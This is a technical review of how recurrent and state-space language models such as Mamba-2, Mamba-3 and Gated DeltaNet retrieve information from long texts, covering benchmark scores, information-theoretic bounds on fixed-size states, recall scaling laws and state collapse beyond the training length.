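Huang puts the training length of the released Mamba-2 models at 2,000 tokens, while Chen and colleagues put it at 8,000 in *Stuffed Mamba*. Mamba-2's passkey score of 62.4% at 8,000 tokens is a success at four times its training length if Huang is right. If Chen and colleagues are right, the model was not tested beyond its training length until 16,000 tokens, where it collapsed.

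Huang's scores indirectly support the shorter training length. Mamba-2 found 60.4% of numbers in essays at 2,000 tokens and none at 4,000, which would be strange if it had been trained on lengths up to 8,000. Transformer++, which Huang describes as evenly trained with Mamba-2, also fell to zero at 4,000. But the passkey scores stayed steady up to 8,000 tokens and fell suddenly to zero at 16,000, as one would expect if the training length were 8,000. The training length remains uncertain without the training records, and only the 16,000-token result is beyond both possible lengths.

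### Models trained for comparison in 2026

Two groups have since trained recurrent models and Transformers from scratch under equal conditions, both using text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Le and colleagues trained models with 500 million parameters on 15 billion tokens and models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens, all with a training length of 4,000 tokens. In *Mamba-3* (2026), Lahoti, Li and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with a training length of 2,000 tokens.

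Mamba-3 changes Mamba-2's update in three ways. Mamba-2 writes only the current token into the state, while Mamba-3 writes a mixture of the current token and the one before it:

h_t = α_t h_(t-1) + β_t B_(t-1) x_(t-1) + γ_t B_t x_t

The layer computes λ_t, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token, and sets β_t = (1 − λ_t) Δ_t α_t and γ_t = λ_t Δ_t. (B_t doesn't include the step size Δ_t here.) When λ_t = 1, the middle term disappears and the update is the same as Mamba-2's. Mamba-3 doesn't have the short convolution used in other recurrent layers, and the mixing partly replaces it.

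The second change rotates pairs of entries in B_t and C_t by angles that depend on the input. This lets the model track things that alternate, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, which Mamba-2 can't learn to do. The third change, which is optional, is a multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) version in which each head adds four key-value products per token, instead of one, to the same grid, so the layer does more computation without a larger state.

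The next table gives the scores of fixed-state models in percent. Where a row lists several tested lengths, the scores are in the same order. State size is the number of values in the whole model's recurrent state, and a dash means no figure is available. The RWKV-4 result is from ∞Bench, with a five-digit key, and the rest are from RULER.

| Model | Parameters | State size | Training length | Tested length | Passkey | Number in essays | UUID in essays | Source |
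|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-4 | 7B | – | 4K | 122K | 0 | – | – | Zhang and colleagues |
| RWKV-6 | 3B | – | 4K | 4K / 8K / 16K | 100 / 100 / 54.4 | 53.6 / 30.4 / 9.6 | 15.2 / 19.6 / 4.4 | Huang |
| Mamba-2 | 2.7B | – | 2K or 8K | 2K / 8K / 16K | 71.6 / 62.4 / 0 | 60.4 / 0 / 0 | 61.6 / 0 / 0 | Huang |
| Mamba-2 | 500M | 17.0M | 4K | 4K / 8K | 97.6 / 68.4 | 97.6 / 45.2 | 28.8 / – | Le and colleagues |
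| GLA | 500M | – | 4K | 4K / 8K | 11.0 / 5.2 | 41.6 / 13.8 | 4.2 / – | Le and colleagues |
| Gated DeltaNet | 500M | 16.5M | 4K | 4K / 8K | 100 / 100 | 84.6 / 24.8 | 30.2 / – | Le and colleagues |
| Mamba-2 | 1.3B | 25.2M | 4K | 4K / 8K | 100 / 99.2 | 79.6 / 55.8 | 27.4 / – | Le and colleagues |
| GLA | 1.3B | – | 4K | 4K / 8K | 47.8 / 13.0 | 93.6 / 31.2 | 29.2 / – | Le and colleagues |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.3B | about 17M | 4K | 4K / 8K | 100 / 99.8 | 83.4 / 56.6 | 6.0 / – | Le and colleagues |
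| Mamba-2 | 1.5B | – | 2K | 2K / 4K | 99.6 / 62.0 | 53.8 / 11.8 | 87.4 / 13.4 | Lahoti and colleagues |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.5B | – | 2K | 2K / 4K | 100 / 99.8 | 93.8 / 49.8 | 68.4 / 34.2 | Lahoti and colleagues |
| Mamba-3 | 1.5B | – | 2K | 2K / 4K | 100 / 88.2 | 95.4 / 50.6 | 81.4 / 34.2 | Lahoti and colleagues |
| Mamba-3, MIMO | 1.5B | – | 2K | 2K / 4K | 100 / 93.0 | 86.0 / 40.4 | 84.4 / 25.6 | Lahoti and colleagues |

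All three versions of Gated DeltaNet scored at least 99.8% on the passkey task, at their training length and at twice that length. The Transformers in both studies scored near 100% at their training length and zero at twice that length. But when Gated DeltaNet had to retrieve a number hidden in essays, its score fell by 27 to 60 points from its training length to twice that length. Le and colleagues give no UUID scores past 4,000 tokens because retrieval collapsed there in every model they tested.

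At 4,000 tokens, Mamba-3 scored 88.2% on passkeys, compared with 62.0% for Mamba-2, and 50.6% on numbers in essays, compared with 11.8%. It matched Gated DeltaNet on the two essay-based tasks but scored lower on passkeys. The MIMO version did better than ordinary Mamba-3 on passkeys at 4,000 tokens but worse on the other two tasks, so the extra computation did not improve retrieval consistently.

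Lahoti and colleagues also tested retrieval from real documents, all cut to 2,000 tokens, a length at which Mamba-3 found every passkey. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Mamba-3 scored 64.5 and the Transformer 67.5. The gap was far wider on two tests of extracting particular facts from documents. Mamba-3 scored 28.5 on one and 23.4 on the other, while the Transformer scored 48.9 and 58.4.

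### The update rule and the filler

The 500-million-parameter Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet models allow a fairly clean comparison of update rules because they have similar state sizes and the same training text and training length, though their depths differ. Mamba-2 has 65 layers of width 1,024, and its state holds 256 numbers per unit of width in each layer, for a total of 17.0 million. Gated DeltaNet has 21 layers with 6 heads each, and each head holds a 256-by-512 grid of numbers, for a total of 16.5 million.

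At 8,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet scored 100% at retrieving passkeys from repeated filler, compared with 68.4% for Mamba-2. Mamba-2 did better at retrieving numbers from essays, scoring 45.2% to Gated DeltaNet's 24.8%. These results fit the expectation that the delta rule, which Gated DeltaNet uses, has an advantage on repeated filler.

GLA scored lowest on the supposedly easiest task. At 4,000 tokens, a 1.3-billion-parameter model retrieved 93.6% of numbers from essays but only 47.8% from repeated sentences. A likely reason is that GLA's update has no separate control over how strongly it writes a token. The repeated filler accumulates in the state, and the forget gate can reduce it only by weakening the passkey too. Mamba-2 can avoid this by using a small step size for filler. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models, but the scores alone show that RULER's three tasks don't form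 a single scale of difficulty for recurrent models.

Le and colleagues also trained a version of GLA with a learned feature map, meant to make its similarity measure behave more like softmax. At the same size and length, this version scored 75.0% on passkeys, up from 47.8%, but only 62.4% on numbers in essays and 1.8% on UUIDs.

### Parameters, state size and training length

Gated DeltaNet's state is nearly the same size at 500 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Both models have 21 layers and the same head dimensions, and Le and colleagues put the state at 64 mebibytes with four bytes per number, or about 17 million numbers. The larger model scored much higher on numbers in essays at 8,000 tokens (56.6% against 24.8%) and about the same at 4,000. It scored much lower on UUIDs at 4,000 tokens (6.0% against 30.2%). The larger model was also trained on more than twice as much text, so its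 improvement on numbers in essays can't be attributed to parameters alone.

The results for the other two designs are also hard to interpret. GLA improved on all three tasks as it grew. Mamba-2's passkey score at 8,000 tokens rose from 68.4% to 99.2%, but its score for finding numbers in essays at 4,000 tokens fell from 97.6% to 79.6%. Mamba-2's state also grew by about half, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the additional parameters from that of the larger state.

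Some of this variation probably isn't due to memory. The 500-million-parameter Transformer in the same study retrieved 40.2% of numbers in essays at 1,000 tokens and 98.2% at 2,000, though the shorter text should be easier. If Le and colleagues used RULER's standard 500 examples, the standard error of any one score is at most about 2 points, so the choice of examples can't explain a difference that large. Each score comes from one trained model, and a second training run of the same design might produce quite a different score. The 500-million-parameter Transformer also retrieved only 12.6% of UUIDs at 4,000 tokens, less than Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet of that size, while the 1.3-billion-parameter Transformer retrieved 82.2%. Small models evidently often fail to reproduce a UUID's 32 digits even when their cache contains all of them.

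These tests isolate state size less than any other factor. Lahoti and colleagues deliberately varied it in models with 440 million parameters and found that Mamba-3 predicted text as well as Mamba-2 while using half the state. However, they did not measure needle retrieval in that comparison.

Training length has a more visible effect. Both 2026 studies tested models at 4,000 tokens. Le and colleagues trained their models at that length, while Lahoti and colleagues trained theirs at half that length. On numbers in essays at 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet scored 83.4% with the longer training length and 49.8% with the shorter one, and Mamba-2 scored 79.6% and 11.8%. The models with the longer training length did better although they were slightly smaller and saw less than half as much text. The size of the effect is uncertain because the studies used different tokenizers, and on UUIDs Gated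 DeltaNet scored lower with the longer training length (6.0%) than with the shorter one (34.2%).

Recurrent models also lose accuracy within their training length, so training on longer texts doesn't remove the problem. In Le and colleagues' study, the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 returned 69.4% of UUIDs at 1,000 tokens, 47.6% at 2,000 and 27.4% at 4,000. At the same lengths, Gated DeltaNet scored 64.4%, 56.0% and 6.0%, while the Transformer scored 93.0%, 94.4% and 82.2%. All three lengths were within the training length, but the longer texts contained more material for the same state to store along with the UUID.

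## How much can a fixed-size state hold?

Most of the recurrent models above lost accuracy as the text grew, while their state stayed the same size. That size limits how much the state can hold, and no design or training can raise the limit. But the models fail far below it, partly because stored items start to interfere with each other long before the state is full.

### Counting the bits

A state of S numbers with b bits each can take at most 2^(Sb) different forms. Suppose a text contains F random values, each with V equally likely possibilities, and a question about any one of them may follow. There are V^F possible sets of values. The model needs a different state for each set, because two texts that leave the same state get the same answer to every later question. So V^F can't exceed 2^(Sb), which means

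F log₂ V ≤ Sb

A state of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each has 16,384 bits. A value with 4,096 possibilities takes 12 bits, so this state can hold at most 1,365 such values.

Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, proves a version that allows a share ε of wrong answers:

F ≤ Sb / ((1 − ε) log₂ V − 1)

It follows that no model can combine constant work per token, a state of constant size, and recall that keeps growing with the length of the text. The proof doesn't depend on how the model updates its state, so it covers forget gates, the delta rule, and memories that are small neural networks trained as the model reads. A better update rule can make fuller use of the state's bits but can't increase their number.

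The bound is usually very loose. Zhou calculates it for a tiny state-space model with two layers of 16 by 64 numbers at 32 bits and a vocabulary of 32 symbols. The ceiling is 18,724 pairs, which Zhou says is far more than such a model recalls in practice. It is also more than the test could contain, since each pair needs its own key and there are only 32 symbols.

Larger models can, in theory, hold even more. The 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 that Le and colleagues trained has 25.2 million numbers in its state, or about 403 million bits at 16 bits each. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits, so by the counting bound this state could hold up to about 26 million such tokens. Yet the model failed to return most UUIDs, which carry 122 bits each, from texts of 4,000 tokens.

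### Interference in a two-number state

Linear attention stores an item by multiplying its key by its value and adding the result to the state. For example, if each key has two numbers and each value has one, the state has two numbers.

Storing the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 2 under the key (0, 1) makes the state (5, 2). The keys are perpendicular, so reading with the first returns exactly 5 and reading with the second returns exactly 2.

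Now store the value 10 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1. The layer adds (6, 8), and the state becomes (11, 10). All three reads are now wrong:

| Key | Stored value | Value returned | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5 | 11 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 10 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 10 | 14.6 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6 |

Each error is the sum of the other stored values, weighted by how much their keys overlap with the key used for reading. Two dimensions allow only two perpendicular keys, so a third key must overlap with at least one of them. Two 16-bit numbers have more than enough bits to encode three small integers, but the layer can't use such a code because it only adds and multiplies.

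The delta rule fixes only part of this. Before writing, it reads the state with the third key, gets 4.6, and adds only the missing 5.4. The state becomes (8.24, 6.32), and the newest item reads back as 10. The two older items read back as 8.24 and 6.32 instead of 5 and 2, so their errors are about half as large as before.

Errors build up more slowly when keys have more dimensions. The dot product of two random unit-length keys with N dimensions is typically about 1/√N in size. It may be positive or negative, so the errors from F stored items partly cancel, and their total is about √(F/N) times the size of one value. In a Mamba-2 head, where N is 128, the error is as large as the value after about 128 items. The model may still answer correctly, since it only has to pick the right token from its vocabulary rather than recover the value exactly.

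### The copying theorem

Jelassi and colleagues turned the counting argument into a theorem about copying. A model reads L random tokens from an alphabet of V and must then write them all out again. For any model with a fixed-size state, they prove that

probability of a perfect copy < 2^(Sb) / V^L

Once the text has ended, the model's output depends only on its state. It can therefore produce at most 2^(Sb) different copies, while there are V^L equally likely strings. A string of 300 random letters carries 1,410 bits. A model with a 1,400-bit state would copy fewer than one such string in a thousand without error, because each missing bit halves the maximum fraction it can copy. A copy with a single wrong letter counts as a failure here, so the same model could still get nearly every letter right.

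"Repeat After Me" (Jelassi et al., 2024) also proves that a two-layer Transformer can copy very long strings. At each step, the Transformer takes the last n tokens it has written, finds the same n tokens in the original, and outputs the token that came next. This fails only if some run of n tokens occurs twice. For a random string of L tokens drawn from a vocabulary of V, the probability of that is below L²/V^n. For 300 random letters (V = 26) and n = 5, it is under 0.8%. The width the Transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, but its KV cache still grows in proportion to the length.

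Trained Transformers seem to use a similar method. When Jelassi and colleagues inserted repeated runs of letters into the strings, accuracy fell only if the runs were five letters or longer.

### Retrieval, and what one attention layer adds

Copying requires the model to reproduce the whole text. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, proved a similar limit for questions with a one-token answer. They considered four tasks on a text of n tokens:

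- returning the token at a given position
- returning the token that followed a given token
- returning the token that followed a given phrase
- deciding whether a token occurs more than a given number of times

A model whose memory grows more slowly than n can't solve any of these four tasks once n is large enough, but small Transformers can solve them all.

In the proof, two people share one recurrent model. Alice runs it on the text and sends Bob only the final state. Bob adds a question and runs the model from that state to get the answer. Bob could ask about any position, so the state must contain the answers to all possible questions, which takes a number of bits proportional to n. Letting the model write out intermediate reasoning doesn't help, because Bob's copy produces that reasoning from the same state and can't recover anything the state has lost.

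The limit also applies to some problems that don't look like retrieval, such as deciding whether a network of n points is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects any two points. Wen and colleagues build a network with two hubs and attach every other point to one hub or the other at random. A final link then joins two neighboring points. The network is a tree if these points belong to different hubs; otherwise, the link closes a loop. The input identifies these two points only at the end, so the model must have stored every point's hub by then.

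Adding a single attention layer after the recurrent ones removes the limit. Wen and colleagues prove that this hybrid can solve all four retrieval tasks directly and the tree problem with written reasoning. With enough reasoning steps, it can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. This is consistent with the counting bound because the new layer's KV cache keeps an entry for every token, so the hybrid's memory grows with the text.

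The theorem shows that suitable weights exist for the hybrid, but not that training will find them. In a small test with networks of 16 to 64 points, Mamba's accuracy fell quickly as the networks grew, even with written reasoning. Mamba with one attention layer did about as well as a Transformer.

### What the proofs imply for ordinary text

Wen and colleagues prove that the longest text from which a recurrent model can retrieve reliably grows at most in proportion to the size of its state. They stress that this doesn't mean recurrent models can't retrieve. A model with a fixed-size state can't retrieve reliably from text beyond some length, but for a large model that length could be millions of tokens.

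The proofs also assume random content, while ordinary text is partly predictable and takes fewer bits to store. That difference could explain why shuffling a passage's words hurt Mamba's copying more than Pythia's.

Another assumption is that the question comes last and could be about anything. Jelassi and colleagues tested how much this matters by training small models to find a short run of tokens in a string and return what followed it. When the models were shown the run after the string, Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those it had been trained on. When they were shown the run first, Mamba succeeded at every length tested and beat two of the Transformer variants, because it could compare each part of the string with the run as it arrived and ignore everything that didn't match. A passkey prompt is somewhere in between, because the number stands out from the filler before the question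 arrives.

A large enough state doesn't guarantee success either. Jelassi and colleagues enlarged Mamba's state until it could hold the whole string, but Mamba still needed about 100 times as many training examples as a Transformer to learn to copy.

Experimental results that agree with the theorems may therefore have other causes. The 64-point networks contain only 62 random bits, which four 16-bit numbers could hold, so a shortage of bits can't explain Mamba's failures there. The same problem affects a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two Wikipedia paragraphs. Wen and colleagues compared a 1.3-billion-parameter Transformer with a Mamba model and a hybrid of similar size, both trained to imitate it. They chose 350 questions that all three models answered correctly from the two relevant paragraphs alone, then added up to six irrelevant paragraphs. Mamba's accuracy fell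 the most when the paragraphs were in random order, while the hybrid, which had four attention layers, did much better. All three models stayed stable when the relevant paragraphs came last. The test shows that Mamba had trouble retrieving information from the middle of other text, but eight paragraphs are far too little text to fill its state.

### How Mamba recalls a fact

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, studied what limits recall before the bits run out. They trained small Mamba models on associative recall and worked out how the models solve it. For the input "A 6 B 3 C 7 B", for example, the correct answer is 3. The method has four steps:

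1. Shift: a short convolution places each token beside the one before it, so that when the layer reads 3 it also has B.
2. Store: the layer represents the value 3 as a vector of D numbers and compresses the key B to N numbers. It multiplies the two vectors into a grid of D by N numbers and adds the grid to the state.
3. Match: when B returns as the question, the layer compresses it in the same way and multiplies the state by it. Stored keys that match the question get a weight near 1, and the others get weights near 0.
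4. Read: the result is close to the vector for 3. The output layer compares it with the vectors of all V tokens and picks the best match.

Koren and colleagues describe Mamba's compression as a hash table. A hash table uses a formula to assign many possible keys to a few slots, so two keys sometimes share a slot. Mamba instead spreads each fact across the whole state, and overlaps between the compressed keys cause interference. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma explains why this can work. It guarantees that V perpendicular vectors can be compressed to about 4 ln V / ε² numbers each, with no two having a dot product larger than ε. The length of the vectors therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, V.

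Koren and colleagues tested whether trained models use this method by multiplying out the learned weights of a simplified, purely linear Mamba. Almost all the nonzero weights connected questions with stored keys, or stored values with outputs. The state itself looked like noise, but projecting it back onto the vocabulary gave a table with clear peaks at the facts in the text.

A one-layer Mamba with N = 16 and D = 64 recalled 16 facts perfectly, even without its forgetting mechanism, output gate and activation function. Without the convolution, accuracy fell to 6%, about what picking one of the 16 values at random would give. The model still had the values but could no longer match them to their keys.

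### How large the state must be

Koren and colleagues show that N × D must grow in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and that this is enough for a high probability of recall. To guarantee recall of every possible set of facts, their hashing method needs N × D to grow with the square of that quantity, because in the worst case all the errors point the same way instead of partly canceling.

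The table compares the requirements for 16 facts and a vocabulary of 1,024, split evenly between keys and values, so each value carries 9 bits.

| Requirement | Size |
|---|---|
| Counting bound, with 16 bits per number | 9 numbers in total |
| About 97% recall by hashing | N × D = 16 × 64 = 1,024 |
| Guaranteed recall without compression | N × D = 1,024 × 1,024, about 1 million |
| Guaranteed recall by hashing | N × D of about 2,900 × 2,900, or 8.5 million |

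The guarantee for hashing is useless at this size, since it requires a larger state than storing everything uncompressed. (The actual state has 2ND numbers, because the layer duplicates its input before the convolution, but the method reads only half of the state.)

### Predicting the probability of recall

For F facts and a single question, Koren and colleagues give the probability of a correct answer as

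p ≈ Φ( √(ND / (F + N)) − √(2 ln V) )

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve is less than x. The formula comes from comparing the correct token's score with the highest score among the other tokens, since the model answers correctly when the correct token's score is higher. The correct token scores about 1. Each stored fact adds noise to every score, equal to the overlap between two keys times the overlap between two values. These overlaps have variances of 1/N and 1/D, so F facts contribute a total variance of F/(ND). The correct value also resembles other tokens slightly, which adds 1/D. The total variance is therefore (F + N)/(ND), and the first term in the formula is 1 divided by its square root. The second term is roughly how many standard deviations the highest of V random scores lies above their average.

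For N = 16, D = 64 and V = 1,024, the second term is 3.72. With 16 facts, the first term is √(1,024/32) = 5.66, and Φ(1.93) is 97%. The table gives this and other cases.

| Facts | One layer | One layer, V = 50,000 | One layer, many questions | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97% | 84% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 32 | 81% | 49% | 71% | 99.8% |
| 64 | 44% | 14% | 32% | 97% |

Recall falls to 50% at about 58 facts because of interference. By the counting bound, the same state of 2,048 numbers could hold 3,640 values at 16 bits per number, about 60 times as many. Koren and colleagues call the method essentially optimal because both limits depend on F log V in the same way. This describes how the required state size grows, but the constant factor is still very large.

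The percentages are rough because √(2 ln V) overestimates the highest rival score. A more precise expression in the paper's appendix gives 3.12 instead of 3.72 for this vocabulary, which would raise the one-layer predictions to 99%, 93% and 68%.

### How well the formula matched trained models

Koren and colleagues trained one-layer models with many combinations of N and D, with three to five runs each. The linear models' accuracies were close to the predicted curve. Full Mamba models followed a curve of the same shape, but only after the researchers halved the predicted noise from stored facts, a correction they chose to fit the data. They also tested a linear model on vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens and texts of up to 4,000 tokens. Accuracy fell faster with vocabulary size than the formula predicts, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 on the scale they used.

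Each reported accuracy comes from the best run for that combination. This suits a study of what a state can hold, but it leaves out runs where training failed to find the solution, so a typical run may do worse than the formula predicts.

With many questions, as in MQAR, recall is somewhat lower because the text after the facts also enters the state. In this version of the task, random padding tokens separate the questions, and about a quarter of the adjacent token pairs in that text look like a key followed by a value. The model stores these accidental pairs too, which suggests how a long text can cause interference even when it contains only one fact. At that rate, one fact followed by 400 random tokens would leave about 101 pairs in the state, and the formula would give a recall of 22%. A model can avoid this by learning not to write irrelevant tokens to its state, but the simplified model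 has no step size to control its writing.

### More layers and more heads

In the simplified model, several layers with small states work like one layer with a large state. Each layer compresses the keys differently and adds its own estimate of the answer, so the errors partly cancel. For Λ layers, ΛN replaces N in the formula. In the experiments, one layer with N = 12, two with N = 6, three with N = 4 and four with N = 3 all reached about 38% accuracy.

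Depth also helps when a key appears several times with different values and the model must return the latest one. A single layer did no better than guessing among the values stored under that key. Two layers solved the problem, since the first could read the old value and the second could write only the difference between the old and new values. Here the model learned the delta rule from training.

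Whether splitting a layer into heads improves recall depends on what the heads share. Mamba-2's heads share their keys and queries and divide the value vector among them, which gives the same recall as one large head. Giving each head its own keys and queries improves recall without changing the number of entries in the state, but it requires more trained parameters. If the heads share their values instead, recall gets worse because each value has to fit in a shorter vector.

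### Limits of the simplified model

Koren and colleagues' proof covers only a linear Mamba without forgetting, gates or normalization. Their experiments on the full model agree with it, but they haven't extended the analysis to RWKV or DeltaNet. The facts are random tokens, and the models are trained only to recall them, while a language model has to use the same state for everything else it needs from the text.

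They also tested four pretrained Mamba-2 models, with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, on lists of random eight-letter keys and five-digit values. Every model's accuracy fell as the lists grew. The largest model did best, but the three smaller ones didn't rank consistently by size. The general trend fits the theory, but this test doesn't check whether the formula predicts a pretrained model's accuracy.

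## Why do recurrent models fail on texts longer than they were trained on?

Interference accumulates gradually, so on its own it should make recall decline gradually as a text grows. The released Mamba-2 models fail more abruptly. Chen and colleagues tested them on retrieving five-digit passkeys from repeated filler text. In texts of up to 8,000 tokens, every size except the smallest (130 million parameters) found the passkey almost every time. In texts longer than 16,000 tokens, accuracy was poor or zero at every size.

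The models failed even when the passkey was near the end of the text. Chen and colleagues separately scored the trials in which it was within the last 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and these scores also collapsed in long texts. Mamba-2 would have done better on a 20,000-token text if it had been given only the last 8,000 tokens. A shortage of space can't easily explain these failures, because a forget gate shrinks the oldest items most, so a model with a full state should lose early passkeys and keep late ones.

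### Mamba-2's state keeps growing

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models never learned to forget. The recurrent state is a sum of everything written so far, with each token's contribution multiplied by all the gate values since. For the first token of a text, this product was still above 0.997 after 8,000 tokens in some heads of the 370-million-parameter model. (An earlier version of the paper puts it above 0.8.)

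A simple case shows why such strong retention is dangerous. Suppose a head writes the same amount w at every token and has a constant gate α. After t tokens, its state is

w(1 − α^t) / (1 − α)

and it eventually levels off at w / (1 − α). At any point, the state has reached a fraction 1 − α^t of its final size. If α^t is 0.8 after 8,000 tokens, the state is at 20% of its final size and will still grow fivefold. If α^t is 0.997, the state is at 0.3% and will grow more than 300-fold. The update is stable in the mathematical sense, but a model trained on 8,000 tokens has seen only the start of the climb.

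The measured states behave similarly. Past the training length, the mean and variance rose sharply in some heads, mostly because of a few extreme entries. Mamba-2 rescales each output to a standard size, so these entries also shrink the normal ones. For example, if an output has 64 numbers that are all about 1 and one of them grows to 1,000, the rescaling divides everything by about 125, and the other 63 shrink to about 0.008. A recent passkey may still be in the state but barely reach the layers above.

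Chen and colleagues call this state collapse. It also occurred in a text made up entirely of line breaks, which contains too little information to overfill the state, so the likelier cause there is repeated addition. The researchers traced the growth largely to B_t, which acts as the key. B_t grew before the step size Δ_t did, while x_t, the value, stayed fairly steady. They don't explain why B_t grows, but the layer computes it from the output of the layers below, so a disturbed state in a lower layer could be the cause.

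### Imposing forgetting without retraining

If Mamba-2 fails because it keeps too much, making it forget should help. Chen and colleagues tried this in three ways, none of which changes the trained weights:

- They lowered the gate α_t and weakened B_t, so that the model forgot more and wrote less.
- They shrank the whole state whenever its norm (its overall size) passed a set limit.
- They subtracted old tokens. The state from r tokens ago, multiplied by all the gate values since, is exactly what the older text contributes to the current state. Subtracting it leaves a state built from the last r tokens alone.

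With each method, the 780-million-parameter model read more than 64,000 tokens without collapsing, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is about the next one. Limiting the norm made predictions noticeably worse on shorter texts, perhaps because it changed the balance between heads.

*Mamba Modulation* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect by scaling the learned constant that sets how fast each head forgets. Factors of 2 and 3 speed up forgetting without weakening what the model writes to its state. On books of 64,000 tokens, the unmodified 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 had a perplexity of 1,479. Scaling by a constant factor reduced this to 13.2, but raised perplexity at 2,000 tokens from 9.5 to 11.1.

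Perplexity is weak evidence of memory, though. The next word of a book depends mostly on recent text, so a model that has lost an early passkey can still predict the next word well. Lu and colleagues also ran a passkey test. They froze the model and trained only the scaling factors on 4,096-token examples. For Mamba-2, adjusting the forgetting constant nearly always worked better than adjusting Δ_t, which changes writing and forgetting together. Adjusting the forgetting constant also worked as well as retraining all the weights, which suggests that the forgetting rates were a large part of the problem.

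### Forgetting disappears as training goes on

A model develops this problem only after enough training. Chen and colleagues trained a Mamba-2 from scratch on sequences of 512 tokens and tested copies saved at different stages. Later copies were better at finding passkeys in short texts, but they collapsed on longer texts, which early copies didn't do. This is the usual pattern of overfitting, in which a model adapts so closely to its training conditions that it does worse outside them.

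Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, saw the same with an 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 trained on 1,024-token sequences. It predicted well on longer sequences until it had been trained on about 13 billion tokens, 7.5 times the amount a common rule for efficient training recommends for a model that size. A longer warm-up, the early phase in which the training steps gradually get larger, also made the failure worse in a smaller model.

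According to Chen and colleagues, recurrent models fail on longer texts because their state is too large for the training length. If everything in a training sequence fits into the state, keeping all of it helps prediction and does little harm, so training does not push the model to forget. A model with a larger state should therefore need longer training sequences. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's results are consistent with this, since their larger models needed longer training sequences before they could handle texts beyond their training length.

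### How the limits grow with state size

Chen and colleagues measured two lengths for Mamba-2 models with different state sizes. One is the shortest training length at which a model no longer collapses. To find it, they gave each model a million line breaks and counted a collapse if perplexity rose to more than twice its highest value within the training length. The other is the longest text in which a model finds more than 95% of passkeys. With N as the number of millions of numbers in the whole model's state, and lengths in thousands of tokens, the fitted laws are

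training length needed to learn forgetting = 5.172N − 4.469

longest accurate passkey recall = 4.756(1.365^N − 1) − 0.742

The 370-million-parameter model has 48 layers of width 1,024, and each layer's state holds 256 numbers per unit of width, for a total of 12.58 million numbers (N = 12.58). For this N, the laws give a training length of about 61,000 tokens and passkey recall up to about 233,000. Chen and colleagues report near-perfect recall at 256,000 tokens. They list this model's state as 12.9 million numbers, apparently because they include the small buffers of the short convolutions, and with that value the second law gives 258,000 tokens. The table applies both laws to the listed state sizes, so the resulting lengths are calculated rather than measured.

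| Parameters | State size, millions of numbers | Training length needed, thousands of tokens | Longest accurate passkey recall, thousands of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36M | 0.8 | below zero | 0.6 |
| 47M | 1.6 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 85M | 2.4 | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| 130M | 4.8 | 20.4 | 15.7 |
| 370M | 12.9 | 62.2 | 258 |

The first law is linear because ordinary text keeps adding new information. If each token adds roughly the same amount, a state twice as large takes twice as long to fill. In the passkey test, the filler repeats and the model has to keep the same five digits however long the text is. Chen and colleagues argue that the limit should then increase with the number of different values the state can take, which grows exponentially with its size.

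That argument explains the curve's general shape but not its steepness. Adding a million 16-bit numbers multiplies the number of possible states by 2^(16 million), while the fitted passkey length grows by a factor of about 1.4. The argument also doesn't explain what the extra states are for, since the five digits would fit into two 16-bit numbers at any text length. How well the gates protect the passkey from the filler probably matters more than the number of possible states.

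Each law is fitted to at most five models, because the largest of the six listed (780 million parameters) isn't one of the fitted points. The exponential has three adjustable constants, and its steep part depends almost entirely on the 370-million-parameter model. That model's limit is uncertain, because 256,000 tokens was the longest text in the test. For the 780-million-parameter model, the straight line predicts a training length of about 95,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues say only that the model still collapsed at training lengths below 128,000 and that they didn't have the resources to train on longer ones. The collapse would contradict the law if they had tried a length between 95,000 and 128,000.

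The 256,000-token result is still impressive because the model was trained only to predict ordinary text, not to do the passkey task. But that model was chosen from many saved copies because it had the best passkey score, and copies with nearly the same prediction error often differed a lot in retrieval. Some of the models needed up to 50 billion tokens of additional training.

### States that never occurred in training

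Buitrago Ruiz and Gu offer a more general explanation, which they call the unexplored states hypothesis. A recurrent model's output depends only on the current token and the current state. In training, the state starts at zero and the text stops after a fixed number of tokens, so training covers only the states that arise within that span. A longer text produces other states, and training does not guarantee that the model handles them well.

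Gu and his coauthors, like Huang, say the released Mamba-2 models were trained on lengths of 2,048 tokens, while Chen and colleagues say 8,000. The shorter figure is probably right, since Gu is one of Mamba-2's two designers. It also fits measurements by Lu and colleagues better. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the largest state norm rose from 175 to 893 between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens of mathematical text, and from 166 to 876 between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens of books. If the training length was 2,048 tokens, Mamba-2 found passkeys at up to four times that length, even though its state was already leaving the range seen in training.

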